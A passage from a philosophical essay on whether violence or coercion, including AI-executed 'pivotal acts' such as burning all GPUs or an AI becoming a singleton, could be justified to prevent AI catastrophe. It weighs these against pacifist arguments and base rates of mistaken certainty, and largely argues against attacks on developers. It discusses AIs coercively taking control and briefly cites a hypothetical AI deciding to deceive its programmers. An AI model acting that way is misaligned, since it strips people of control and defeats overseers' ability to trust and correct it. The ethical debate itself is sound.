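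A pivotal act, as defined, does not have to involve force. In one of Arbital's examples, a limited AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed, so they could do a century of work on AI alignment in under four days. Another example is a large increase in human intelligence. The coercive example is an AI that stops anyone from creating a hostile superintelligence, "in the nice case, only temporarily" and with an acceptable amount of collateral damage. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a LessWrong post, argues that most people picked up the term from context without reading the definition. Many now use it only for coercive acts.

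Yudkowsky's usual example of such an act is to "burn all GPUs", which would coerce every other AI developer and anyone else who owned the chips. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) quotes his 2022 argument that stopping a single company would achieve little because some other group would destroy the world a year later. He also argued that no AI could stop everyone and still be weak enough to be harmless. Anyone who tried to stop everyone would therefore have to trust a dangerous AI to work properly the first time.

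People can make new chips, so the act by itself would have only a temporary effect. If the AI then kept the factories closed by guarding them, it would have gone from carrying out one decisive act to being a singleton.

### What planning the act does to the planners

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, had met at least a dozen people who seriously wanted the first safe AI project to shut down all the others by force. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch (2022) agrees with them that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and that if the first project is safe but the world lets the rest continue, one of the others will probably cause it. He denies that the first project must therefore destroy the others' hardware. Long before that point, he thinks, the project will have developed surprising abilities that it can show to influential outsiders, who can help to regulate everyone.

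He objects mainly to the years of preparation. A laboratory with such a plan has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, and other institutions will not want to work with it. As the laboratory grows, its staff will start to distrust one another too, because a newcomer with doubts looks like someone who might betray the plan. If the staff get a powerful AI, they will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves, and may do something rash that makes extinction more likely.

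Staff also change jobs, so rivals will hear of the plan. Those rivals will fear for their property and perhaps their own safety, and will take more risks to build advanced AI first. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that the head of such a laboratory would have reason to fear the staff, because people willing to override everyone else's boundaries for the greater good might one day override their employer's for the same reason.

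These are predictions, and Critch was glad to report that the leading laboratories didn't seem to have such plans. But the predictions are plausible for the same reason that de Garis's Terrans and Cosmists might fight a war neither side wanted, and the harm would occur even if the laboratory never carried out its plan. Anyone who assesses a pivotal act has to include that harm.

Critch does not object to destroying hardware as such. He thinks humanity should be able to shut down a runaway AI in an emergency, even one belonging to an irresponsible country, but that AI companies should not be the ones planning the shutdown. He prefers a "pivotal process", in which several states and companies each carry out part of the change in their own territory. Such a process would alarm people less than one group trying to change the whole world at once.

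The usual reply is that such a process would be too slow. One commenter on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* thought the people Critch was criticising doubted that anyone could persuade global institutions to act, and had not made a logical mistake. "Humanity should do X", the commenter wrote, is not a plan. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* partly supports this reply. It warns that AI may force decisions far faster than human institutions are designed to make them, leaving no time for extended deliberation.

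But the laboratory would also have little time to check that its own AI was safe. Suppose the act would work 90 per cent of the time if the laboratory got a safe and powerful enough AI before anyone else, and it has a 10 per cent chance of doing that. The plan then works 9 per cent of the time, and it frightens the other laboratories whether it works or not. Another commenter suspected that most supporters would accept low odds like these and say that the odds for regulation are lower still. They may be right, but fear and racing would also make regulation less likely, so the chances of the two plans are not independent. Forethought recommends preparing in advance, and governments that had already agreed on rules would have much less to negotiate in a crisis.

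### Whether wisdom gives a right to rule

People who plan to control the transition usually believe that they, or their machine, understand it better than everyone else. In September 2001, members of the Extropians mailing list, an early transhumanist forum, discussed whether superior understanding would entitle anyone to rule. In the thread *Questions about the Singularity*, Mark Walker (2001) recalled Plato's view that philosopher-kings and guardians could use force and deceit to make the many obey, because only they understood what a good life was. He asked whether beings who became far wiser than us after a singularity could do the same.

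Charles Hixson (2001) answered that they could do so only if wiser people may already compel less wise people today, an idea he called a "generally discredited postulate". He also thought the question would no longer arise because everybody would be post-singularity by then. Walker replied that some humans might refuse to enhance their minds for religious or ethical reasons, so the gap in wisdom would remain.

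Hixson's comparison is a good one. A professor of medicine may know much better than her neighbour what he should eat, but that doesn't entitle her to lock his fridge. Someone might object that the gap between a far wiser being and us would be more like the one between parents and small children, and parents do coerce their children. Goertzel similarly compares the nanny to a friendly, intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. But other adults can see when parents treat their children badly and step in, whereas nobody could check on a being far wiser than everyone else. Plato's many have the same trouble, since by his account they can't tell what is real from what only seems so, and would presumably be just as bad at telling a philosopher from an impostor.

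Samantha Atkins (2001) asked what the wiser beings should do if their opponents used force first, and whether they should stand by while ordinary humans wiped each other out or perhaps put them in a simulated world until they grew up. Anders Sandberg (2001) replied on 11 September, about three hours after the first plane hit the World Trade Center. "A stone is not an argument", he wrote, and people who start to accept stones as arguments will end up with burning skyscrapers. He would defend himself if attacked, and he thought it right to step in when people were killing each other, because nobody has a right to kill. He would kill only in self-defence. Beyond that, he thought a superintelligence could offer rewards and disincentives but would have no right to use force or alter people's minds, "even if I was Omega itself".

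In Sandberg's view, anyone may use force to stop a murder, but wisdom gives nobody a special right to improve peaceful people by force. The disincentives he proposes need a limit, because a large enough penalty is also coercion. People who believe that a reckless AI project is about to kill everyone can say they are stopping a killing, without claiming a right to rule. For that justification to hold, they have to be correct about the project.

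### Boundaries as part of a good outcome

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith also separates defending people from improving the world by force. He distinguishes two fears about Clippy, an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips. Clippy might kill people and take their property, or it might gain so much influence that most of the future's resources become paperclips. To consider the second fear alone, he imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding humans who love paperclips and become the most powerful group on Earth through honest work. He would regard a universe of paperclips as a catastrophic waste, but he thinks other people could not justify violence against the sect in the way they could against an invader.

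Carlsmith argues that good values include more than wanting good results. A nice person also gives some weight to what others want because they want it, and respects the boundaries around their bodies, property and private business. If he is right, a group that seized the world to fill it with joy would damage part of what it was trying to bring about. He adds that coercion will increase as people treat more differences in values as grounds for it, unless everyone ends up with the same values.

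Carlsmith allows force against aggressors and thinks outsiders may sometimes cross a boundary to stop a worse violation inside it, such as child abuse or genocide. His view might therefore permit a pivotal act against a project that would probably kill everyone. Such an act would be much harder to justify on his view if the project were safe but had different aims. The AI Nanny would go further than he allows, because it would block technologies that threatened its goals even if they endangered no one.

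His argument also matters for what the winners do afterwards. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that programmers who could take over the world should have their AI act on what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, instead of on the programmers' own wishes. Carlsmith would also give a say to AIs whose interests matter morally, if people were already sharing the world with them. Sharing influence this way would make a takeover fairer, but people would still not have agreed to it.

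### When people resist

A pacifist who opposes only killing and injury can accept an AI that quietly switches off a computer, whereas one who opposes domination would object even if nobody were hurt. Both also face the problem that nobody can guarantee in advance that the coercion will stay bloodless, because that depends partly on how the people being coerced respond.

Most people who resisted a controlling power would probably give in. A machine with enough robots could often stop the rest by locking a door or cutting off their electricity. But if one person in a million resisted so fiercely that only injury would stop them, that would be 8,000 people worldwide. The controlling power would have to injure them or let them continue, and letting even one continue could defeat its purpose if a single project could destroy the world. Goertzel's list of goals doesn't prohibit injuring people,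 although the goal of helping to end involuntary death would count against killing them.

Governments could do far more damage than individuals by resisting, especially if they saw the takeover coming while they still had armies. Destroying hardware also counts as violence if it endangers the people who work beside the machines or depend on them, and Critch expects rival developers to fear this.

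Critch's own alternative does not avoid the problem. Commenting on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Yudkowsky asked what sort of violence Critch envisioned against countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers. He said he had talked of burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening these plans are, and that a plan can sound less frightening just because it is vague. The challenge is fair, and a group of states would have to answer it much as treaty drafters do. Still, countries in a distributed process could refuse, bargain or leave, and others could take their side if the enforcers behaved badly. A true singleton could defeat all such resistance, perhaps without hurting anyone, but then no one could remove it if it turned out to be bad.

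## The pacifist objection

Pacifists would refuse to take part in almost all the force considered so far, from a private attack on a company to the bombing of a rogue data centre under a treaty. Their reasons differ, and some are outweighed once enough lives are at stake.

Absolute pacifists reject all violence, whatever its results. Anti-war pacifists object to war in particular, usually because it kills innocent people, and many of them would let a person fight off an attacker. Contingent pacifists think a war could be just in theory but that modern wars almost never are. Pragmatic pacifists mainly argue that violence usually turns out badly and that people are poor at spotting the exceptions. These groups overlap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pacifism* adds that some people, including certain clergy, treat nonviolence as a personal vow and don't think it binds everyone. They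 might refuse to fly a bomber without condemning a pilot who did.

### Refusing all violence

Leo Tolstoy thought a Christian could not kill even to save a child. In *Letter to Ernest Crosby on Non-Resistance* (1896), he considered the example people always put to him, in which the only way to stop a robber from killing a child is to kill the robber. Tolstoy replied that whoever kills the robber certainly takes a life, but doesn't know until the last moment whether the robber would have killed the child. That person also doesn't know what the robber or the child would have gone on to do, and so can't show that the exchange was good. Tolstoy thought a Christian could plead with the robber or step between him and the child, but could do no more than that.

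The point about uncertainty is weak in this example, because someone who sees the knife come down knows enough about what will happen. Tolstoy's main reason was religious. He believed people know what God requires of them but never know what will come of their acts, so they should do what God requires and stop guessing at the results. He thought that for someone who has lived this way long enough, violence becomes as impossible as torturing a child to death is for a good man, even if the torture would save a hundred people.

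Tolstoy was more persuasive about politics. When two enemies fight, each thinks its violence is justified, and nobody can check which is right. He blamed the Inquisition and the terrors of every revolution on people who supposed they knew what the world needed. He also pointed out that in seventy-five years he had never met the robber "except in discussions", while he constantly saw real violence that people excused with examples like this one.

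Mohandas Gandhi allowed a little more. In "Brute Force", a chapter of his dialogue *Hind Swaraj*, a reader asks whether it would be wrong to hold back a child who is about to put its foot in a fire. Gandhi answers that this is force of a different order because the adult uses it only for the child's benefit, whereas Indians who used force against the English would be serving their own interests. A group that shut down a reckless AI laboratory would fail Gandhi's test because, although it could say it was saving the laboratory's staff too, it would mostly be protecting everybody else.

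Gandhi told Indians to resist their rulers by refusing to cooperate with them. The rulers could govern Indians only as long as they agreed to be governed.

### Killing the innocent in war

The philosopher Robert Holmes (2016) defends a narrower position. He argues that there is a moral presumption against war, and that neither just war theory nor the reasons governments gave for recent wars overcome it. In an earlier book he wrote that a war cannot be just, however good its cause, "if it utilizes indefensible means". In his view, the means are indefensible because they involve killing innocent people.

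In *Conditional and contingent pacifism*, Parkin (2017) sets out three premises that this argument requires. The first, that modern war inevitably kills innocent people, is hard to deny. By one estimate he cites, hostilities in the twentieth century killed 54 million civilians and 33 million soldiers. The second is that it makes little or no moral difference whether the killers intended those deaths or merely foresaw them, since otherwise armies could excuse civilian deaths as side effects. The third is that the duty not to kill is much stronger than the duty to save. Those Parkin calls conditional pacifists think it is so much stronger that no war that kills innocent people is permissible, even if it saves more of them. Contingent pacifists think such a war can be permissible, but only if it saves a very large number of people for each innocent person it kills.

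McMahan (2010), in *Pacifism and Moral Theory*, rejects contingent pacifism but gives a strong argument for it. Many philosophers believe that intentions make no difference to whether an act is permissible. If they are right, and an army may kill ten bystanders as a side effect of saving fifty people, then a terrorist may kill ten people on purpose to save fifty. Anyone who wants to rule out terrorism in all but extreme cases must therefore forbid killing ten people even to save a hundred, or perhaps five hundred. Hardly any modern war could meet that standard, so anyone who accepts it must be a contingent pacifist. McMahan avoids this conclusion because he thinks intentions do matter.

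The pacifist objection is awkward for people who condemn attacks on AI researchers but would accept the deaths of a few cleaners and guards in an air strike on a data centre. They can reply, as McMahan does, that the pilot doesn't aim at the cleaners. They can also argue, as Yudkowsky does, that the difference is who uses force and under what rules, but then they have to explain why a treaty makes the cleaners' deaths acceptable.

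The right ratio is a matter of judgement. Parkin suggests 1 to 20 as an example, so a war that killed 10,000 innocent people would have to save 200,000. He doubts that real wars do this well, and wonders whether even the Allies' war against Hitler saved more innocent people than died in it. His comparison is a little unfair to the Allies, because the roughly 39 million deaths he mentions include people the Axis killed, and the Allies' duty not to kill covers only the people they killed themselves.

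According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Holmes limits his claim to war "in today's world" partly to avoid discussing the Second World War, which he calls a special and complex case. The reviewer, who is sympathetic to pacifism, thought this was a mistake, since most people already agree that nearly all wars were idiotic but reject pacifism because of the war against Hitler. People who fear superintelligence think they face another special case, so they have the same reason to be unsatisfied with his argument.

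### Caplan's common-sense case

The economist Bryan Caplan does without a theory of innocence or intention. Caplan (2010), in *The Common-Sense Case for Pacifism*, argues from three premises:

1. The immediate costs of war are clearly awful.
2. The long-run benefits of war are highly uncertain.
3. A war is morally justified only if its long-run benefits are substantially larger than its short-run costs.

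To support the first premise, he values a life at $5 million, which makes 200,000 deaths as damaging as the loss of a trillion dollars. For the second, he allows that the Napoleonic Wars and the Second World War may have brought decades of peace, but thinks the French Revolution and the First World War prepared the way for worse horrors. Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting found that foreign policy experts are much too confident in their predictions, which makes it hard to fight only the wars that will turn out well.

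Caplan bases the third premise on the fact that almost everyone thinks it is wrong to murder a random person and use the organs to save five others. He infers that a war must save more than five innocent people for each one it kills, though he thinks the ratio should be much higher. He concludes that pacifism is a sound guide in practice, but admits that he would break it in some conceivable circumstances.

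Tyler Cowen, also an economist, objected in Marginal Revolution's *Bryan Caplan defends pacifism* (2011) that whether pacifism works depends on the time and place. A pacifist England might have done better in 1914 but probably not in 1939, and pacifism today could doom Taiwan. Caplan replied on Econlib (2011) that this would be good advice for someone omniscient. A government that thinks it faces a merciless aggressor may be right, but the aggressor's demands may be limited, or a worse aggressor may be waiting to exploit the aftermath. Governments seldom know which situation they are in, so he thinks a general policy of not fighting does surprisingly well.

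The argument is harder to apply to superintelligence, because the possible benefit is so much larger than in any past war. If all 8 billion people might die, the ratio of five to one rules out very little. An act that kills a million people would satisfy it by cutting the risk of extinction by 0.0625 percentage points, and Parkin's ratio would require only 0.25 points. The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise, and how much that premise supports it depends on what Caplan means by the third. In 2010 he wrote that people should be "reasonably sure" of very good consequences before they kill. The Libertarian Institute's *How to Tell if a Politician is Evil or Ignorant* (2022) gives a later version, which requires only that the *expected* benefits substantially exceed the costs.

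Those standards can conflict. Suppose extinction is certain unless somebody stops a project, and an attack would kill a million people and have a 1 per cent chance of stopping it. The attack would save 80 million lives in expectation, eighty for each person it kills, so it easily passes the later test. But there is a 99 per cent chance that it would kill a million people and everyone else would die anyway, so nobody could be reasonably sure that it would do any good. Caplan's argument restrains people who believe in astronomical stakes only if he keeps the stricter wording, and they would ask why a small chance of saving everyone should count for so little.

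The economist John Quiggin takes a similar view of revolutions in a passage that Caplan reproduced on Econlib. He writes that most revolutions fail, and that most of the successful ones produce a new tyranny and eventually a return to the old order. He argues that once a movement starts killing, its list of legitimate targets grows from soldiers to propagandists, collaborators and people who only wanted to stay neutral. He also thinks people are often wrong to believe that an injustice will never end without violence. He offers no data for these claims. His example of a supposedly immovable regime was Saddam Hussein's, which he thought looked less permanent in light of the Arab Spring. The repression that followed in several Arab countries has weakened that comparison.

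Quiggin permits self-defence, defence of others (with more qualifications), and resistance to slavery by any means necessary. One reader thought Caplan had exaggerated how much he and Quiggin agreed, since Quiggin seems to accept defensive wars. Caplan doesn't oppose self-defence either, but he thinks it is virtually impossible to fight a war of self-defence without recklessly endangering bystanders.

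### Whether violent means spoil the end

Many pacifists believe that people who use violence to reach a good end will reach a different one. Gandhi wrote, "The means may be likened to a seed, the end to a tree". The claim is partly a prediction about what violence causes and partly a moral judgement about what it achieves, and the two need different evidence.

Gandhi's story about a thief illustrates the prediction. A man whose house has been robbed gathers an armed band to punish the robber, for the good of the neighbourhood. The robber gathers his own band and starts robbing the neighbours, whom he had never bothered before. The man arms the neighbours, more robbers join in, and everybody ends up living in fear. Gandhi contrasts him with a man who leaves his doors open, and the robber, puzzled, repents. Gandhi admits that robbers will not always do this, and only claims that love works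 better than arms in most cases.

Violence might also change the outcome because the people who win a violent struggle are those who were best at violence, and they may be bad at governing. They also keep their weapons, their informers and their habit of treating opponents as enemies. The army that fought for Parliament against Charles I later shut Parliament down. A laboratory that seized control of the transition would probably be run by people chosen for secrecy and ruthlessness, and if it had built its AI to defeat rivals, the most powerful system in the world would be designed for attack. These are inferences from the pacifist argument, but Critch has much the same worries about what planning a pivotal act does to a laboratory's staff.

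Violence may tend to bring bad rulers to power, but it doesn't always do so. One reader of Caplan's post cited Bruce Porter's *War and the Rise of the State*, which argues that governments often give people more freedom in return for their support in a war. American women, for example, won the vote after their industrial work in the First World War. West Germany and Japan became peaceful democracies after the Allies bombed and occupied them. Even a tendency is serious, though, when the winners might control a singleton, because a bad singleton might never fall as bad revolutionary governments eventually do.

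The moral version of the objection applies even if the violence causes no later harm. In Gandhi's example, your watch is stolen property if I take it by force, my own property if I buy it, and a gift if I get it by begging. If I take it by force, it remains stolen even if nobody is hurt afterwards and I treat the watch well. Similarly, if a group killed its opponents, brought about a prosperous transition and gave up power the next day, the survivors would enjoy the prosperity, but they would not have a future that people had freely chosen. According to the Satyagraha Foundation's *Means and Ends in Gandhian Politics*, Gandhi was almost alone among political thinkers in judging politics by its means more than its ends.

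Something gained by wrongful means can still be valuable, however. The moral version of the objection is strong against forcing people into a utopia whose value lies partly in their freedom, but much weaker against force that would prevent extinction, because the people it saved would be alive however they were saved. To object in that case, a pacifist has to say that the killing is wrong in itself.

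### Narveson's charge of inconsistency

In *Pacifism* (1965), the philosopher Jan Narveson argued that pacifists contradict themselves when they say that nobody should ever resist violence with force. He thought they hold this view because they believe that people have a right not to suffer violence. But anyone who has a right, he argued, also has a right to use as much force as necessary to prevent others from infringing it. Pacifists therefore deny something that their own belief implies.

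Fabre (2014), in *Jan Narveson, 'Pacifism'*, replies that Narveson's argument assumes what he needs to prove, since pacifists deny that a right to something includes a right to do whatever is necessary to protect it. Most other people should deny it too, because it would entitle me to kill dozens of bystanders if that were the only way to stop you from pinching my nose. Fabre also notes that pacifists can oppose killing and maiming without opposing every kind of force, so they can accept some forms of punishment.

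Nearly fifty years later, Narveson conceded that "contradictory" was perhaps going too far and called pacifism self-defeating instead. This criticism applies better to some pacifists than to others. A pacifist who wants as little killing as possible has a problem if refusing to kill one murderer leads to ten murders. A pacifist who treats "do not kill" as a side-constraint has not defeated his own aim, since he wasn't trying to minimise the number of killings, but he still has to justify not helping the ten victims.

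### Defending other people

The usual example is a murderer attacking your mother. Tolstoy would not kill the murderer, but most anti-war pacifists would allow it, and McMahan thinks this creates a problem for their position. He imagines a lethal attack that a witness can stop only by killing the attacker. The witness is 99 per cent sure that the attacker is guilty, but there is a 1 per cent chance that he is an innocent man defending himself against the apparent victim, who attacked him earlier.

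If the witness kills him, she has a 99 per cent chance of saving an innocent person and a 1 per cent chance of killing one. That is 99 innocent people saved for each one killed, so a pacifist who demands a ratio of 100 to 1 would have to let the victim die, which hardly anyone thinks is right. Parkin's ratio would allow the witness to act if she is more than about 95 per cent sure. This is more reasonable, but it also makes war easier to justify.

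Parkin answers that risks don't have to work like this. It may be wrong to kill one person to save a hundred, and still be permissible to expose one person to a 1 per cent risk of death to save another. McMahan also points out that people risk killing pedestrians whenever they drive to the cinema, for no important purpose. Parkin accepts that we should reduce such risks where we can. He adds that war is different because the deaths are certain, even if nobody knows beforehand who will die. This seems right about a war as a whole, but less clearly right about a single strike on a remote building at night, which might well kill nobody.

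An attack on AI developers is very unlike McMahan's example, though some people may want to describe it as defending others. His witness can see the attack, and killing the attacker will end it. An engineer at an AI company hasn't attacked anyone. Any harm her work might cause lies in the future and depends on many other people's decisions, and her employer would replace her. McMahan holds that people can be liable to harm only if harming them is necessary to achieve some good, and that civilians who contribute only remotely to an unjust war are rarely legitimate targets. Both claims give even a philosopher who rejects pacifism good reason to condemn such an attack.

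### One killing that would save everyone

Most pacifists would accept killing one innocent person if it were certain to prevent human extinction and nothing else would. Parkin thinks that killing one person would most likely be justified, and might even be obligatory, if it were the only way to stop 10,000 innocent people from being killed. He admits that this is a problem for conditional pacifism, which he has tried to preserve by treating such emergencies as tragedies in which every choice is seriously wrong. Contingent and pragmatic pacifists can accept the killing without this problem, because they already hold that results can justify an exception.

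Tolstoy would refuse to kill an innocent person even to save everyone. He thought that people could invent a hard case against any moral rule, including the rules against lying and stealing, and that such a case shows how badly they want to break the rule, not that the rule is wrong. This is a shrewd remark about motives, but it leaves open what to do if the case is real, and Tolstoy's own answer depends on a trust in God that many readers won't share. Without that trust, letting everyone die to avoid killing one innocent person looks like a terrible choice, especially since that person would die too.

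The example is clear because it removes every doubt, so a pacifist who accepts it concedes very little in practice. A review of Holmes's book makes a useful comparison with duelling. We condemn duelling without exception, although two people might some day have good reasons to fight something like a duel. Allowing the practice, or forbidding it with many exceptions, would do far more harm than one justified duel could do good. Similarly, someone could accept that one killing might be right in an imaginary emergency and still oppose any public rule that allows people to kill when they believe they are saving the world. The comparison is weaker if missing a single justified exception means extinction, since no duel ever had stakes that high. How much weaker depends on whether people could recognise the exception when it came.

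### Rules against starting violence

Some people accept force only against those who use it first. The Ayn Rand Lexicon's *Self-Defense* states this rule and contrasts it with pacifism, arguing that a society that gave up retaliation would be at the mercy of the first thug who came along. Among futurists, Stolyarov judged Jethro Knights's war by roughly this rule. Sandberg, who said that "a stone is not an argument", applied much the same rule even to a superintelligence.

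The rule clearly forbids forcing the transition on people who merely vote against it, because that would be starting the violence. It is much less clear about stopping a dangerous project by force. Bostrom would count reckless work on a technology that could kill everyone as aggression. The builders would say they had used no force against anyone, and both sides could sincerely claim to be following the rule.

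Robin Hanson, the economist who doubted Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, comes closer to pacifism. In a comment on Econlib (2010), he agreed with Caplan, but based his view on what he called "simple deal-promoting consequentialism". He could endorse wars needed to keep good mutual defence agreements, but thought very few recent wars were like that. He was writing about war in general. If he applied the same view to AI, he might more readily accept force against a country that had signed a ban and broken it than against one that had never signed.

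### Police, and an enforced ban on AI

Critics often ask pacifists whether they would disband the police, since any law needs some enforcement. Caplan would not, and he says that a policeman who fought crime the way armies fight wars would go to jail. This contrast explains why many anti-war pacifists accept policing but not war. Police are supposed to pursue particular suspects, answer to courts and hold their fire when bystanders are in the way. Armies bomb and shell places where people live, and they kill conscripts who may have had little choice about being there. The contrast is between good policing and ordinary war, so a pacifist who relies on it should also object to police who behave like soldiers.

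Tolstoy rejected even this much. He thought a Christian could not take part in a trial that might end in a death sentence, or in seizing other people's property by force. He also saw that nonviolence can't be made compulsory, and asked, "Who is going to compel men?"

These arguments are about robbers, empires and ordinary wars. The last column of the table gives their most likely implications for an AI ban, which are inferences.

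| Kind of pacifism | Police | War | A ban on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute, as in Tolstoy | Not if they use violence | Never | Persuade people not to build it and refuse to help, but seize nothing by force |
| Conditional, as in Parkin | Yes, if they don't kill innocent people | Never, as long as wars kill innocent people | Inspections, fines and arrests, but no strike that would foreseeably kill an innocent person |
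| Contingent | Yes | Only to save vastly more innocent people than it kills | The same, with a strike only if it would very probably prevent a catastrophe |
| Pragmatic, as in Caplan | Yes | Only with good evidence of a very large benefit | The same, with the burden of proof on whoever wants the strike |

All pacifists except absolute ones could therefore accept most of MIRI's draft agreement. Inspectors, export controls on chips and penalties for companies are closer to policing than to war. Sanctions are harder to classify, because they can deprive innocent people of food or medicine. Even Tolstoy could support a voluntary agreement, and Gandhi's method of refusing to cooperate could apply too, since nobody can build a superintelligence without engineers, chips and electricity. If enough engineers and suppliers refused to help, a ban might need little force, although one willing and well-supplied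 group could still defeat it.

Pacifists would disagree most sharply about the threat of air strikes to enforce the ban. A conditional pacifist who thinks the bombing would be wrong can hardly ask a government to make the threat sincerely, and a bluff would mislead other countries about when that government would use force. Such a pacifist would have to support a ban without air strikes and accept that a determined government might break it. A contingent pacifist could support the threat, but only by believing that a government would know when force was justified.

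## Whether anyone could know that violence was necessary

A contingent pacifist who supports the threat of air strikes has to trust a government to know when to carry it out. The instrumental position requires the same kind of trust, because someone has to judge whether its conditions are met, usually before the danger is obvious to everyone else. Its defenders think people could sometimes judge this correctly. Some critics reply that people are especially bad at judging their own reasons for violence, while others say that even honest, unbiased people would make too many mistakes.

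### Noble reasons for taking power

Yudkowsky argued in October 2008 that human minds are unreliable on this question. *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* starts from an evolutionary account of revolutions. Rebels sincerely believe they are morally better than the corrupt rulers they want to replace, but power then corrupts them too, without their having planned it. Their ancestors included people who felt equally righteous, took power, used it for their own benefit and left more descendants. If that account is right, taking power will tend to seem altruistic whether or not it is, so seeming altruistic is poor evidence that it would help anyone else.

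Yudkowsky calls this "running on corrupted hardware". His remedy is a rule against whatever the corrupted reasoning tends to recommend, such as "do not murder even for the good of the tribe". People only know what *seems* good for the tribe, so a rule that allowed beneficial murders would in practice allow any murder that somebody believed was beneficial. The rule therefore has to forbid even murders that really would help the tribe, absurd as that sounds. A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, a later discussion of the post, argued that a tribe with the firm rule does better than one that permits cheating whenever the tribe would benefit.

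Philosophers often test such rules by imagining that you can save five people from a train only by pushing one person in front of it. Yudkowsky suggests that someone who accepts the rule could reply that no human can be as certain of the facts as the example requires. He admits that this "seems like a dodge", since people can be forced to make terrible choices, and every legal system accepts that some innocent people will go to prison. He thinks humans should obey the rule because the results are awful when they reason without it, not because he thinks killing one person to save five is wrong in itself. One of his readers pointed out that philosophers such as R. M. Hare had already discussed the gap between humans and ideally rational agents.

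The evolutionary argument is stronger against a laboratory that plans a pivotal act than against a person who attacks an AI company alone. The laboratory's staff would end up with enormous power. Someone acting alone will probably go to prison and gain no power, so a bias towards self-interest doesn't obviously explain their belief that violence is necessary. A wish to be a hero might explain it, but that is a different bias and needs its own evidence.

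### Ethical injunctions

Six days later, in *Ethical Injunctions*, Yudkowsky gave an argument that does not depend on selfishness. An ethical injunction is a rule against doing something even when it seems right, because anyone who thinks it is right is more likely to be mistaken than correct. His example is never to murder an innocent person who has helped you.

Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with an unfinished AI that decides it ought to deceive its programmers. The most likely explanation is that the programmers got its goals wrong. He would want the AI to shut down automatically at that point, without considering whether it should, because it would use the same faulty goals to decide.

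Yudkowsky also warns against "black swan bets", which are acts that sometimes go disastrously wrong for reasons the person never thought of. We can learn from history that a kind of act is dangerous in this way even when nobody can say beforehand what will go wrong. He accepts that some of these acts would turn out well, but that isn't a good reason to take the risk, just as the fact that some lottery tickets win isn't a good reason to buy one.

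Yudkowsky argues that if people add these dangers to the calculation and violence still comes out ahead, the second calculation might be as corrupt as the first. He had also noticed that people who thought they had outgrown their ethics always wanted looser rules and rarely looked hard for alternatives. This is only his impression, but it is some evidence of bias, because honest mistakes should sometimes make people too strict.

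### How often a person who felt certain would be right

Suppose people consider using violence to prevent a catastrophe in 100,000 situations, and it is necessary in 1 in 1,000 of them. Suppose also that they recognise 90 per cent of the cases where it is necessary and wrongly judge it necessary in 5 per cent of the others.

| | Violence is necessary | Violence is not necessary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
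| **The person feels certain that it is** | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| **The person does not** | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| **Total** | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

These people judge about 95 per cent of all situations correctly. But of the 5,085 who feel certain that violence is necessary, only 90 are right, or about 1.8 per cent. Situations that require violence are so rare that even a low rate of false alarms produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

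The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If violence were necessary in 1 in 10 situations, a person who felt certain it was necessary would be right two-thirds of the time. Violence is necessary only if the particular act would prevent a disaster and nothing peaceful would. That is much less common than great danger, though someone who expects superintelligence to kill everybody may think we are in such a situation now. If violence were necessary in only 1 in 1,000 situations, people who felt certain would be right at least half the time only if they wrongly felt certain in no more than about 1 in 1,100 of the others.

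People who think the stakes are very large could answer that even a 1.8 per cent chance of being right is enough. The table shows about 55 mistaken judgements for each correct one, so acting on certainty does more good than harm if a correct act does over 55 times as much good as a mistaken act does harm. This condition would be easy to meet if a mistaken act did no harm beyond killing a few people, since a correct one might save everyone. But mistaken violence may also make a catastrophe more likely, for example by discrediting people who work on safety. If a correct act lowers the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, acting on certainty does net harm once each mistaken act raises that risk by more than about 0.18 points.

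### The "Sarah Connor" thread

In May 2011 a LessWrong user started a discussion titled *Sarah Connor and Existential Risk*. Sarah Connor is the heroine of the Terminator films, who sets out to kill an engineer because his work will lead to a machine that makes war on humanity. The user reasoned that an uncaring AI is probably easier to build than a friendly one, so whoever ignores friendliness will probably finish first. The user called the only solution they could see "morally abhorrent" and hoped others could suggest a better one. After strong objections, the user deleted most of the post and said it was armchair speculation, not a proposal.

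Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, gave the answer that other commenters praised most. He wrote that in any plausible situation the attacker would almost certainly worsen humanity's prospects for an unlikely and limited gain, so the act would have terrible expected consequences. He thought hypothetical cases mislead people by asking them to suppose that an act with bad consequences has good ones. A strict utilitarian can accept this argument without adopting any rule against killing. Its weakness is that it relies on a prediction about how such attacks turn out, which the thread did little to test.

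Much of the remaining argument was about a line of Yudkowsky's, "Bad argument gets counterargument. Does not get bullet." One commenter said that it ruled out starting violence, but not defending oneself or others. Others answered that waiting for the first blow makes no sense if it will kill everyone. A third view was that people can't predict the future well enough to justify striking first. They will sometimes expect a blow that was never coming, and if they wait, perhaps nobody gets hurt. Waiting works well when the main danger is a mistaken prediction, but it gives no protection against a first blow that would kill everyone.

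Another commenter wrote that pacifism is "not intrinsically ethically privileged", and that it can be wrong not to shoot, for instance when someone neglects a duty to protect others because of the risk. This is a fair ethical claim, and many pacifists would agree that their position needs an argument, but it doesn't help anyone recognise when shooting is right. A commenter who defended pre-emptive violence in principle also admitted to not being qualified to decide on it, and would only have informed the relevant government agency and competent AI researchers.

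The hardest reply to answer came from a commenter who wrote that countless people have thought they must kill a nonviolent person to save the world, and that "We have no evidence that those thoughts have ever been correct". This is good evidence that false alarms are common, but weaker evidence that real cases never occur. If such a killing had ever saved the world, it would probably look like an ordinary murder, since the disaster it prevented would never have happened. If someone had once failed to prevent human extinction, nobody would be alive to count the case. We can therefore learn a good deal from the historical record about the 5 per cent in the table, but much less about the 1 in 1,000.

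### The unilateralist's curse

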